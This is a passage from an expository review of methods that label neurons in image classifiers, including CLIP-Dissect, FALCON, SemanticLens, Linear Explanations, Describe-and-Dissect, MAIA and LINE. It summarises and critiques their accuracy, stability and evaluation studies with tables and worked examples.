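| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The 95.0% is impressive partly because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures of each class, so at least half of the 100 images that SoftWPMI uses for each neuron must show something else. The figure may still slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings for plain WPMI by how well they worked on this same network's output neurons, and they may have tuned SoftWPMI in the same way.

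The probing set matters almost as much as the function. Replacing ImageNet's photographs with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures from 100 other classes, halves SoftWPMI's accuracy.

A user who doesn't know what a neuron detects can't supply a list that is sure to contain the answer. Oikarinen and Weng therefore also used general word lists and measured how close each label came to the class name. They turned both into vectors with a sentence encoder, a language model trained to give phrases of similar meaning similar vectors, and computed the cosine similarity:

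| Method | Probing set | Concept set | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.30 |
| MILAN | ImageNet validation | none | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | Broden | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
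| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

CLIP-Dissect scores higher than Network Dissection even with Broden's vocabulary, so its longer word list explains only part of its lead. The comparison with MILAN is less informative because MILAN was trained to describe regions inside images, and an output neuron has no activation map to define those regions. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) leaves MILAN out of its test on output neurons for that reason.

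The fairest comparison with Network Dissection uses a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, 267 of which have names in Broden. Both methods used Broden's images and words, but only Network Dissection used the human annotations. CLIP-Dissect labelled 58.1% of the 267 corresponding neurons correctly, compared with 43.8% for Network Dissection.

The output neurons in these tests are easier to label than hidden neurons. Training pushes an output neuron to respond to only one nameable class, whereas a hidden neuron may respond to several things or to a pattern that has no name. The test photographs also include good examples of every class, and CLIP is good at recognising the kinds of object that ImageNet contains. A method that fails on output neurons is unlikely to work on hidden neurons, but 95% accuracy on output neurons doesn't mean that 95% of the labels on hidden neurons are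 right.

### How well the labels fit hidden neurons

Oikarinen and Weng relied mainly on human judgement to evaluate the labels of hidden neurons. Two evaluators each judged 500 neurons, 50 chosen at random from each of five layers in each of two networks, for a total of 1,000 judgements. They saw the ten images that activated each neuron most and decided whether the label described them. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. A "maybe" could mean that the label fitted about half the images, or was accurate but too general.

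The average was 0.655. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons and opposite answers ("yes" and "no") for only 2.4%.

Oikarinen and Weng later ran a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with up to 200 neurons per layer and three raters per neuron. The raters rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5.

| Layer | Two evaluators, ResNet-18 | Two evaluators, ResNet-50 | Crowd, ResNet-18 | Crowd, ResNet-50 |
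|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| layer1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| layer2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| layer3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| layer4 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

The crowd's average rating for CLIP-Dissect's labels was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree". As a baseline, Oikarinen and Weng also had raters judge labels picked at random from the word list, and these averaged 2.61. CLIP-Dissect therefore closed only about 40% of the gap between random labels and a perfect score of 5. Some of the shortfall must come from careless raters, since random labels should score close to 1. Some also comes from neurons that no single word could describe.

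In both studies, labels fit best in the first layer and worse in the middle of the network. Labels with low SoftWPMI scores also tend to fit worse. Neurons that scored above 0.16 received an average rating of 0.75 from the two evaluators, and the rest averaged 0.53. By this cutoff, 69.7% of neurons in the ResNet-18 and 77.8% in the ResNet-50 are "interpretable". But Oikarinen and Weng chose the cutoff from these same ratings, and the labels of neurons below it still fit about half the time.

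The raters saw only ten images per neuron, so Oikarinen and Weng also sampled images from further down the ranking. For the neurons with the highest scores, the labels mostly fitted the top 0.1% of images, but images in the top 1% and 5% increasingly showed things only loosely related to the label. Colour labels fitted these lower-ranked images better than object labels did.

Part of this is unavoidable. In a probing set of 50,000 images, 0.1% is 50 images, which is all that ImageNet's validation set has for one class. A perfect detector of school buses would run out of school buses at that point, and the next images in its ranking would have to show something else. SoftWPMI also uses only the top 100 images, so it fits the label to the very range in which the label then looks good. (Oikarinen and Weng did make one check that doesn't depend on looking at exemplars, in which they used the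 labels to predict the class of an image.)

A more direct test is to generate pictures of whatever the label names and show them to the neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 200 neurons with the highest average activation in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101. Pictures of CLIP-Dissect's labels activated the ResNet-50 neurons at 31% of their maximum on average, and the ResNet-101 neurons at 36%. Many of the labels could still be good, since an average can't be expected to come near the maximum. But some were plainly wrong. For example, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "miniature schnauzer" to a ResNet-101 neuron that responds to green sports courts. Pictures of miniature schnauzers didn't activate it at all, while pictures of a "green court" activated it at 23% of its maximum.

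CLIP-Dissect can also give several neurons the same label. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), it labelled 64 hidden neurons of a scene classifier from a vocabulary of 20,000 words but used only 22 different words. As with the six lamp detectors of 2014, a shared label can hide differences between neurons.

A neuron's label can also change with the probing images. Yan and colleagues drew 100 random samples from Broden's images, with replacement, and ran CLIP-Dissect on each. On average, a neuron's most frequent label came up in 66.9% of runs for a ResNet-50, 53.7% for a ConvNeXt and 51.2% for a vision transformer. On the transformer, it took about six different labels per neuron to cover 90% of runs. Network Dissection was more stable on the ResNet-50 (79.2%) and the transformer (91.3%) but much less stable on the ConvNeXt (27.8%).

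A method can return the same wrong word in every run, so a stable label isn't necessarily accurate. But a label that turns up in only half the runs depends heavily on which pictures were in the probing set. Because the program can reuse the stored activations and CLIP vectors, the 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time with Broden's 1,198 concepts. With 20,000 words, however, they took longer than all the other steps together.

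### Correct labels for things the images don't show

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect using CIFAR-100, which contains no pictures of dogs or birds, as the probing set. CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of the 118 output neurons that detect dog breeds, and the right species for 22 of the 59 that detect birds. It identified the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

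Network Dissection cannot label a neuron with a concept that appears in no image, because that concept's IoU is 0. A captioning method such as MILAN is also unlikely to name an absent concept, such as a heron when the images show dolphins.

CLIP-Dissect can do it because it chooses the word that fits this neuron's images better than it fits other neurons' images, even if the word describes them poorly. CLIP presumably gives "little blue heron" a low score for any dolphin, but a slightly higher score than "school bus", and a higher score for these dolphins than for the pictures that activate other neurons. If both CLIP and the classifier represent some dolphins as slightly similar to herons, perhaps because of their colour or outline, that similarity is enough to produce the label.

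Guessing one of the 1,000 class names at random would be right 0.1% of the time, so getting 46 out of 118 right shows that the two networks' associations have a lot in common. But a CLIP-Dissect label doesn't prove that the neuron responds to what the label names, because the method can assign a label without showing the neuron any pictures of that thing. Nobody had shown these neurons a heron, for example. Oikarinen and Weng could tell which labels were right because they knew the class names, and the same procedure gave the wrong breed to the other 72 dog neurons. A user has no class names to check a hidden neuron's label against, so the label is a hypothesis, and testing it requires pictures of what it names.

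CLIP also associates pictures with things that are not visible in them. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that many factors besides an object's presence can raise its CLIP score, and that CLIP's numerous biases push scores up or down. In one of the ResNet-50 layers that Yan and colleagues examined, CLIP-Dissect returned words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", which name nothing a photograph could show directly.

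### "Zebra" for stripes

The same reliance on association causes most of the method's known failures. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "zebra", though it probably just detects stripes. It labelled another, which seems to detect blue, "underwater", a mistake that human annotators also made. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, it labelled several neurons "snorkeling", while MILAN's descriptions of them mostly mentioned blue and green objects.

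These labels fit the exemplars, since underwater photographs are blue, but they don't reliably predict how the neuron responds to other images. A neuron that detects blue will also respond to a blue wall. The error is most obvious in early layers, whose filters cover too small a patch to recognise a zebra, and much harder to spot in later layers. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but is labelled "cat" because cats often sit in them.

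Like INVERT, CLIP-Dissect can't separate things that appear together, because it ignores where in the picture the neuron was active. Oikarinen and Weng call this the main limitation of their method compared with earlier ones. In their worst example, it made CLIP-Dissect miss entirely that a neuron responds to white backgrounds. CLIP tends to react to whatever is prominent in an image, as *CE-FAM* (2025) also found, and has trouble with finer details.

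*CE-FAM* also warns that a very large concept set adds noise from irrelevant words. Labels did keep improving in the output-neuron test as the list grew from 3,000 to 20,000 words, but the longer lists were more likely to contain the class name or something close to it. For a neuron that responds to a plain colour or texture, the short list already has the right word, and each extra word is another chance for an irrelevant label such as "snorkeling" to score higher.

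The method also depends on how well CLIP's training covers the subject. Oikarinen and Weng expect the method to work less well on networks trained for specialist tasks, such as classifying astronomical images. Because CLIP is a separate component, users can replace it with a model trained on data from the field. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) keeps the three steps but uses a model trained on mammograms to label neurons in networks that analyse breast X-rays.

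A better CLIP wouldn't remove the limit of one word per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng tried joining pairs of words from the 100 best for each neuron and found the first results promising but inconsistent.

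## Describing neurons that respond to several concepts, 2023 to 2026

CLIP-Dissect gave the label "lobster" to one neuron in the last block of a ResNet-50. For the same neuron, Network Dissection returned "hand" and MILAN returned "human hands". Oikarinen and Weng (2024) conclude in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that it responds to both crustaceans and wind instruments. The hand labels probably come from images of people playing the instruments.

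Suppose a neuron responds to 50 photographs of crustaceans and 50 of wind instruments in a set of 50,000. A method that has to return one concept can choose "crustacean", which fits only half of the photographs that activate the neuron, or a broader word such as "object", which fits all hundred but also tens of thousands that don't activate it, and so predicts almost nothing. A logical formula can name both concepts, but can't show how strongly the neuron responds to one compared with the other.

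### FALCON: several words, minus the misleading ones

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, which gives each neuron a short list of words. FALCON collects the images that activate the neuron above a high threshold and crops them using GradCAM, which uses gradients to find the parts of an image that raise an activation. For each crop, it uses CLIP to find the five closest captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the internet.

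FALCON then breaks the captions up into nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. If *T* is the set of crops and *C*(*q*, *p*) is the CLIP similarity between crop *q* and its caption *p*, the score of a word *w* is

$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q \in T}\ \max_{p \text{ containing } w} C(q,p)$$

A crop counts as 0 for a word if none of its captions contains that word. FALCON keeps words that score above about 0.08. At a typical similarity of 0.3, a word passes if it appears in the captions of roughly a quarter of the crops, so FALCON can keep words for two unrelated concepts.

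The last step removes words that don't distinguish the exemplars from similar images. FALCON looks for images in which the neuron's activation is below average but the other neurons in the layer respond much as they do to the exemplars. It extracts words from these images and deletes them from the neuron's list. For one neuron, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" (a breed of dog) and "corded". White dogs of other breeds barely activated the neuron, so FALCON deleted "white" and "dog" and kept the other four.

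Crowd workers judged that 84% of FALCON's top six words per neuron were related to the exemplars and not to the weakly activating images. In a second study, of 115 neurons, they chose FALCON's words as the best description 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. The design of this study strongly favoured FALCON, because workers had to pick the description that fitted one group of images but not the other, and only FALCON had used both groups.

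FALCON also leaves most neurons unlabelled. It requires more than ten images whose activation exceeds the layer's mean by 16 standard deviations. Kalibhat and colleagues put the share of neurons that pass at "roughly 20%", but it varies widely between versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways:

| Training method | Neurons that pass |
|---|---|
| BYOL | 25.6% |
| SimCLR | 21.9% |
| MoCo | 17.7% |
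| DINO | 16.7% |
| SimSiam | 8.0% |
| SwAV | 6.0% |
| Supervised (class labels) | 0.7% |

The first six training methods use no class labels. FALCON excludes between 74% and 99% of the neurons, depending on the network, and the 99% figure is for the supervised network. The filter measures only the strength of the activations, so an excluded neuron may still represent a describable concept. Kalibhat and colleagues rescale each image's activations to a vector of length 1 and set the threshold for the supervised network at 0.27. To pass, one neuron out of 2,048 must account for about 7% of the vector's squared length, which few neurons would do even if they had a clear meaning. The filter also makes FALCON hard to compare with other methods. Kopf and colleagues couldn't test FALCON on randomly chosen neurons, and in a ResNet-18 they could apply it only to layers 2 to 4.

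Even some neurons that pass the filter are polysemantic. One neuron in the DINO network responds to mushrooms and water towers. Another, number 763, responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals. Kalibhat and colleagues found that images that activate such a neuron are much more alike if they also activate a second one. Images that activate both 763 and 1927 show the texture of morel mushrooms, and those that activate 763 and 1007 show coral reefs.

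This suggests that neuron 763's contribution depends on which other neurons are active. But requiring two neurons to be active always narrows the set of images. Kalibhat and colleagues also counted a group as interpretable only if its images were similar as measured by CLIP, so this selection partly explains why the groups they report look coherent.

### What WWW and SemanticLens add to CLIP matching

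Two later methods also use CLIP to match cropped exemplars to words. *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) lets the number of labels vary from neuron to neuron. It scores each concept by its average cosine similarity to the exemplars, minus the average similarity of an empty template such as "a photo of", and keeps every concept whose score exceeds a fixed fraction α of the highest score. It takes "major" concepts from whole images and "minor" ones from crops.

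Subtracting the template's similarity changes how many concepts pass the cutoff but not their order, because the same value is subtracted from every concept's score for a given neuron. Suppose three concepts have similarities of 0.29, 0.27 and 0.21, the template has 0.20, and α is 0.7. Without the subtraction, the cutoff is 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.203 and all three pass. With it, the scores are 0.09, 0.07 and 0.01, the cutoff is 0.063, and only the first two pass. CLIP similarities cover a narrow range, so a relative cutoff would be nearly useless without the subtraction.

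WWW also draws heatmaps for individual predictions. It estimates how much each neuron contributed to the prediction, then adds up the activation maps of the most important neurons, weighted by their contributions. The heatmap shows where those neurons were active, and their labels appear next to it.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, summarise each neuron as one vector. SemanticLens takes about 30 exemplars, crops away the parts that contributed least to the activation, and averages the CLIP vectors of the crops. It then gives the neuron the closest label from a list, or no label if the similarity is below a threshold.

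The main benefit of SemanticLens is that users can search a network's neurons by text. A user can type "watermark", for instance, and find the neurons whose vectors are closest to that word's vector. It can also compare two networks by finding the most similar neuron in the second network for each neuron in the first, then averaging these similarities.

Averaging across exemplars removes incidental backgrounds, which helps when a neuron responds to one concept. But for a polysemantic neuron, it can produce a label that fits none of the concepts. Suppose half of the exemplars show lobsters and half show flutes, and "lobster" has a similarity of 0.30 to the first half and 0.14 to the second. Its average is 0.22, so the method would instead choose a vague word with a similarity of 0.23 to every exemplar. Dreyer and colleagues also compute a polysemanticity score for each neuron, so users can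 at least identify labels that need a closer look.

### Linear Explanations: a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 method, Linear Explanations, labels a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the training images, including those that activate it weakly.

They included weak activations because the images that activate a neuron most strongly account for little of its total effect on the network. They set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The 15 most strongly activating images, which MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 100, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5%. The strongest images do have a larger effect than others, since 15 images are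 0.03% of the set, but the half of the images that activated a neuron least still accounted for over a fifth of its effect.

Weak activations can also reveal a second concept. For example, neuron 136 in the last block of the ResNet-50 activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dogs.

The method starts with a matrix *P*, whose entry *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability that concept *i* is present in image *j*. Oikarinen and Weng fill the matrix in one of two ways. One of them, "Label", uses the images' class labels and broader categories such as "crustacean", so every entry is 0 or 1.

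The other version takes its probabilities from SigLIP, a pair of encoders similar to CLIP. SigLIP's training treats each pairing of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas CLIP's makes the texts compete. That suits images with several concepts, because "dog" and "sofa" can both get a probability near 1. If *Tᵢ* and *Iⱼ* are the vectors for the concept and the image, then

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(a \, T_i \cdot I_j + ab)$$

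where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng choose the constants *a* and *b* so that the probabilities match ImageNet's human labels as closely as possible.

Let *q* be the list of the neuron's activations, one per image. The method looks for weights *w* that minimise

$$\lVert w^{\top}P - q^{\top} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\eta}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + \eta \lVert w \rVert_1\right)$$

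The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, with λ controlling its strength. η is set to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the sum of the weights' absolute values. This kind of penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, but Oikarinen and Weng found it hard to get down to about five concepts with it alone, so they added a greedy search.

The greedy search starts with an empty label and tries adding each of the ten concepts with the highest weights. For each one, it fits a small model without a penalty and checks how well the predictions correlate with the activations on a separate 10% of the images. The best concept enters the label if it raises the correlation by more than 0.02. The search repeats this with the remaining concepts until none raises the correlation enough or the label has ten concepts. The Label version gave neurons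 in the ResNet-50's last block 4.4 concepts on average, and the SigLIP version gave them 4.7. Keeping the five highest-weighted concepts predicted activations about as well, so the main benefit of the greedy search is that it adapts the label's length to each neuron.

### A worked prediction

For the neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "lobster", the SigLIP version gives

4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44

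To predict the activation for a picture, one multiplies each weight by the probability that the concept is present, then adds the constant. The probabilities below are invented:

| Picture | seafood | crustacean | wind instrument | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster on a plate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 7.49 |
| Crab on a beach | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Flute player | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.56 |
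| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

The Label version gives 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. It predicts 2.92 for both the lobster and the crab, because its probabilities can only be 0 or 1. When the categories don't overlap, the least-squares prediction for each is its average activation. The formula therefore means that the neuron averages 2.92 on crustaceans, 1.77 on wind instruments and 0.47 on everything else. This is easy to understand, but the formula can't reproduce the neuron's highest activations, which exceed 4.5 for the top 0.1% of images.

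### How well the sums predict activations

Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels by simulation, adapting a procedure that Bills and colleagues developed in 2023 for neurons in language models. A model called the simulator takes the label and an image and predicts the neuron's activation. For ImageNet networks, the test used 10,000 images that were not used to fit the labels. The simulator was a different, larger SigLIP model. They treated a label of one word or phrase as a sum with a single weight of 1.

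The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over all the neurons in the second-to-last layer:

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations (Label) | Linear Explanations (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
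| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Linear Explanations had an advantage here because it minimises squared error, which is close to maximising correlation, and because several concepts can predict a neuron's activations better than one can. Label length can't fully explain its higher scores, though, because on the two vision transformers (ViT), the SigLIP version's labels averaged fewer than two concepts and still scored at least twice as high as CLIP-Dissect's.

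The SigLIP version's lead over the Label version is less certain, because the SigLIP version's labels come from the same family of models as the simulator. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model as the simulator, the lead on the ResNet-50 shrank by about half, as the SigLIP version's score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and the Label version's from 0.29 to 0.25.

Even a correlation of 0.38 means the predictions account for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Results were lower in a second test, in which Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. They scaled the score so that predicting the neuron's average for every image gives 0 and a perfect prediction gives 1. The SigLIP version scored 0.073, the Label version 0.043, and the three older methods between 0.014 and 0.022.

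Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of the shortfall comes from neurons that have no simple description, but the labels or the simulator could also contribute. Their experiments don't separate these causes, and changing the simulator alone lowered the SigLIP version's score by a fifth. In earlier layers, its correlations were between 0.22 and 0.27, partly because the method ignores where in an image a neuron is active.

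### Proposing labels that aren't on the list

FALCON gets its words from existing captions. WWW, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations choose theirs from a fixed list. To extend such a list, Bouanani and colleagues generated new candidates for each neuron with vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and write text.

Like FALCON, they contrast the exemplars with similar images that activate the neuron weakly. For each exemplar, a program searches the images that activate the neuron less than average and picks the one with the most similar CLIP vector. They then give the vision-language model a grid of nine exemplars and a grid of their nine counterparts, and instruct it to describe what appears only in the first grid.

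The method was tried on 200 features of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. With three proposals per feature, the contrasting images raised the number of different labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. In one case, the exemplars showed women in various settings and the contrasting images showed mostly men, and the proposals then consistently named women.

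Bouanani and colleagues next added the proposals to a list of class names from ImageNet-21k and had several methods choose from it. One of these was their own, Contrastive Semantic Projection, which modifies SemanticLens. Before averaging, it subtracts from each exemplar's CLIP vector φ⁺ the part that points in the direction of its counterpart φ⁻:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma \, \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle \, \phi^-$$

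With γ = 1, the whole shared part disappears, and smaller values leave some of it in. Bouanani and colleagues scored all the labels with the same generated-picture test that they applied to CLIP-Dissect. As a percentage of each neuron's maximum activation, the averages for the ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Class names only | With proposals from exemplars | With proposals from both grids |
|---|---|---|---|
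| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 32.4% | 34.1% |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4% | 39.1% | 41.2% |

Every method improved with more candidates, and most of the gain came from having any proposals rather than none. Adding the contrasting images helped less, and in a ResNet-101 it lowered the Linear Explanations score from 38.5% to 36.9%.

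The subtraction works well when a neuron's real concept often appears with something more conspicuous. For a feature that responds to spider webs, the older methods returned "spider" or "garden spider", while the new one returned "spider web". But the subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the counterparts showed other animals in the same habitat, and the subtraction removed so much of the animal concept that the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

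Proposals should matter most where no good list exists. In a test on skin images, the original list contained only eight diagnoses. Proposals based on both grids raised the labels' correlation with the activations by 35% on average, compared with 13% for those based on exemplars alone. One new label was "longitudinal nail streaks", which no list of diagnoses would include.

### Readability and predictive accuracy

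A new phrase can be more exact than any word on the list, but one phrase can't cover both crustaceans and wind instruments. A weighted sum of concepts covers both but is harder to read.

The argument for weighted sums is that a label is a claim about how a neuron responds, and weighted sums predict those responses better. They can also include concepts that activate the neuron only weakly. Bouanani and colleagues' results support this argument, even though they seem to have scored only one concept per neuron for Linear Explanations. They found that labels from Linear Explanations, using class names only, had an average correlation of 0.28 with the activations across four sets of neurons and features, compared with 0.24 for their own method. A later crowdsourced study also ranked Linear Explanations first.

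A short phrase is easier for people to use as a label. Few readers can combine five weights and five probabilities in their heads, and some of the concepts are obscure, such as "leporid", the family that includes rabbits. The weights also depend on how the method estimates probabilities, so the apparent importance of one concept relative to another can change between versions. For the crustacean neuron, the weight for wind instruments is about half that for crustaceans in the Label version but nearly equal to it in the SigLIP version.

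A sum can also predict a neuron's responses well while leaving out what its concepts have in common. For one randomly selected neuron, the SigLIP version returned 5.03 × ocarina + 2.77 × birdhouse + 2.28 × rodent + 1.98 × harmonica + 0.52. An ocarina is a small wind instrument with finger holes, and birdhouses and harmonicas also have dark openings, so the neuron may respond to small dark holes. If so, "small dark holes" would be a shorter description and would better predict the neuron's response to a colander, and the sum would have the same fault as the formula for the rail detector.

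When a neuron responds to unrelated things, no single phrase covers them all, so shortening its label means leaving something out. On the ResNet-50, cutting the SigLIP version's labels from five concepts to four lowered the average correlation from 0.377 to 0.355. Oikarinen and Weng let the user choose between shorter and more complete labels by setting how much a concept must improve the prediction to be included.

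## Language models that propose and test labels, 2024 to 2026

Bouanani and colleagues tested finished labels by generating pictures of them and checking whether the neurons responded. Other researchers have built this test into the labelling process. A language model proposes a description, an image generator draws pictures of it, and the method keeps or rejects the description based on the neuron's activation on those pictures.

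The generated pictures can show combinations that the probing set lacks. For example, if every lamp in the set is in a bedroom, a program can generate a picture of a lamp on a lawn and test whether the neuron still responds.

### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues built their 2024 method, Describe-and-Dissect, from existing models, so it requires no training. The probing set consists of ImageNet's validation images and Broden. The method also takes the images that activate the neuron most, crops them around the active regions, and adds the crops to the probing set, so that a small detail can be an exemplar by itself.

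BLIP, an image-captioning model, then describes each exemplar. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, is given only the captions and writes five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common. It can't use anything in the pictures that the captions leave out. If BLIP's captions for the exemplars of Zeiler and Fergus's grass neuron had mentioned only the things in the foreground, no candidate would have contained the word "grass".

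To choose among the candidates, the program has Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw ten pictures of each. It runs all 50 through the network and ranks them by the neuron's activation, with rank 1 for the strongest. For candidate *j*, it takes the ranks of the five most activating pictures, squares them and averages the squares to get *R*ⱼ. The score is

$$\mathrm{score}_j = (5 - \mathrm{rank}(R_j)) \cdot E_j$$

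where rank(*R*ⱼ) is 1 for the candidate with the lowest average, and *E*ⱼ is the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's pictures and the exemplars.

Suppose the best five pictures of "shark" have ranks 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and those of "blue water" have ranks 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The averages of the squared ranks are 25.4 and 51.6. If these are the two lowest averages, the first factor is 4 for "shark" and 3 for "blue water". "Blue water" can then win only if its pictures resemble the exemplars over a third more closely than the shark pictures do. The neuron's response therefore usually determines which label wins, while *E*ⱼ lowers the score of a candidate whose pictures activate the neuron but look unlike the exemplars.

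Bai and colleagues tested the labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using 800 neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each neuron, three workers saw the ten images that activated it most, rated the labels from four methods on a scale from 1 to 5, and picked the best label.

| Method | Rating, ResNet-50 | Picked as best, ResNet-50 | Rating, ResNet-18 | Picked as best, ResNet-18 |
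|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

The lead is large, but the workers saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly, which favours a method that summarises captions of those images. Bai and colleagues also used the images that their own method had found. They argue that their probing set contains those of the other methods, which is a reasonable defence of the choice of images but not of showing only ten.

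In a smaller study of 200 neurons, Bai and colleagues left out the generated pictures and used the language model's first candidate label. The average rating fell from 3.97 to 3.84, and in the first layer it didn't change. The captions and summaries therefore account for most of the labels' appeal to raters. For one neuron, testing candidates with generated pictures replaced "visual elements" with the more specific "colorful festive settings".

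However, these ratings could hardly have shown the test's main benefit. The test is meant to separate the concept a neuron responds to from things that merely appear with it in the probing images, but labels of either kind fit the ten images equally well.

### MAIA and synthetic neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a language model that also takes images as input and plans a series of experiments on a neuron. MAIA uses tools to retrieve the neuron's exemplars, generate new images, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's activation for each. It then revises its hypothesis and runs another experiment, whereas Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidate labels once and never revises them.

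Editing an image gives cleaner evidence than generating a new one, because the edited version can differ from the original in a single respect. If a neuron's exemplars show men in bow ties, an agent can remove the tie and leave the man. A large fall in activation suggests that the neuron responds to the tie, and an unchanged activation rules this out.

Hidden neurons have no known correct labels against which to grade an agent like MAIA, so Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons, programs whose output follows a rule they had chosen. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is also present. MAIA's descriptions of these neurons and of neurons from trained networks were comparable to those of human experts who could run their own experiments.

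Synthetic neurons are a better test than output neurons in one respect, because they include the mixed and conditional behaviour that makes hidden neurons hard to label. But each follows a rule that fits in a short phrase, so a method can do well on them and still mislabel a trained neuron that follows no such rule.

### LINE: revising a label over ten rounds

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) criticises agents such as MAIA as complex and hard to inspect. Its method runs a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) and an image generator (SDXL) in a fixed loop. It needs access only to the neuron's activations, not to the network's weights.

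The program starts with ImageNet's 1,000 class names and averages the neuron's activation over 50 photographs of each class. It puts the five highest-scoring names and five random ones on a scoreboard, then scores these ten again using generated pictures. In each round, the language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept of one to three words. SDXL generates five pictures of the concept with varied camera angles and lighting, and the neuron's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept that summarizes the three highest-scoring ones. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

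Zaigrajew and colleagues publish the full record for one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. The neuron's list of scored labels began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62.

| Round | Proposal | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
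| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

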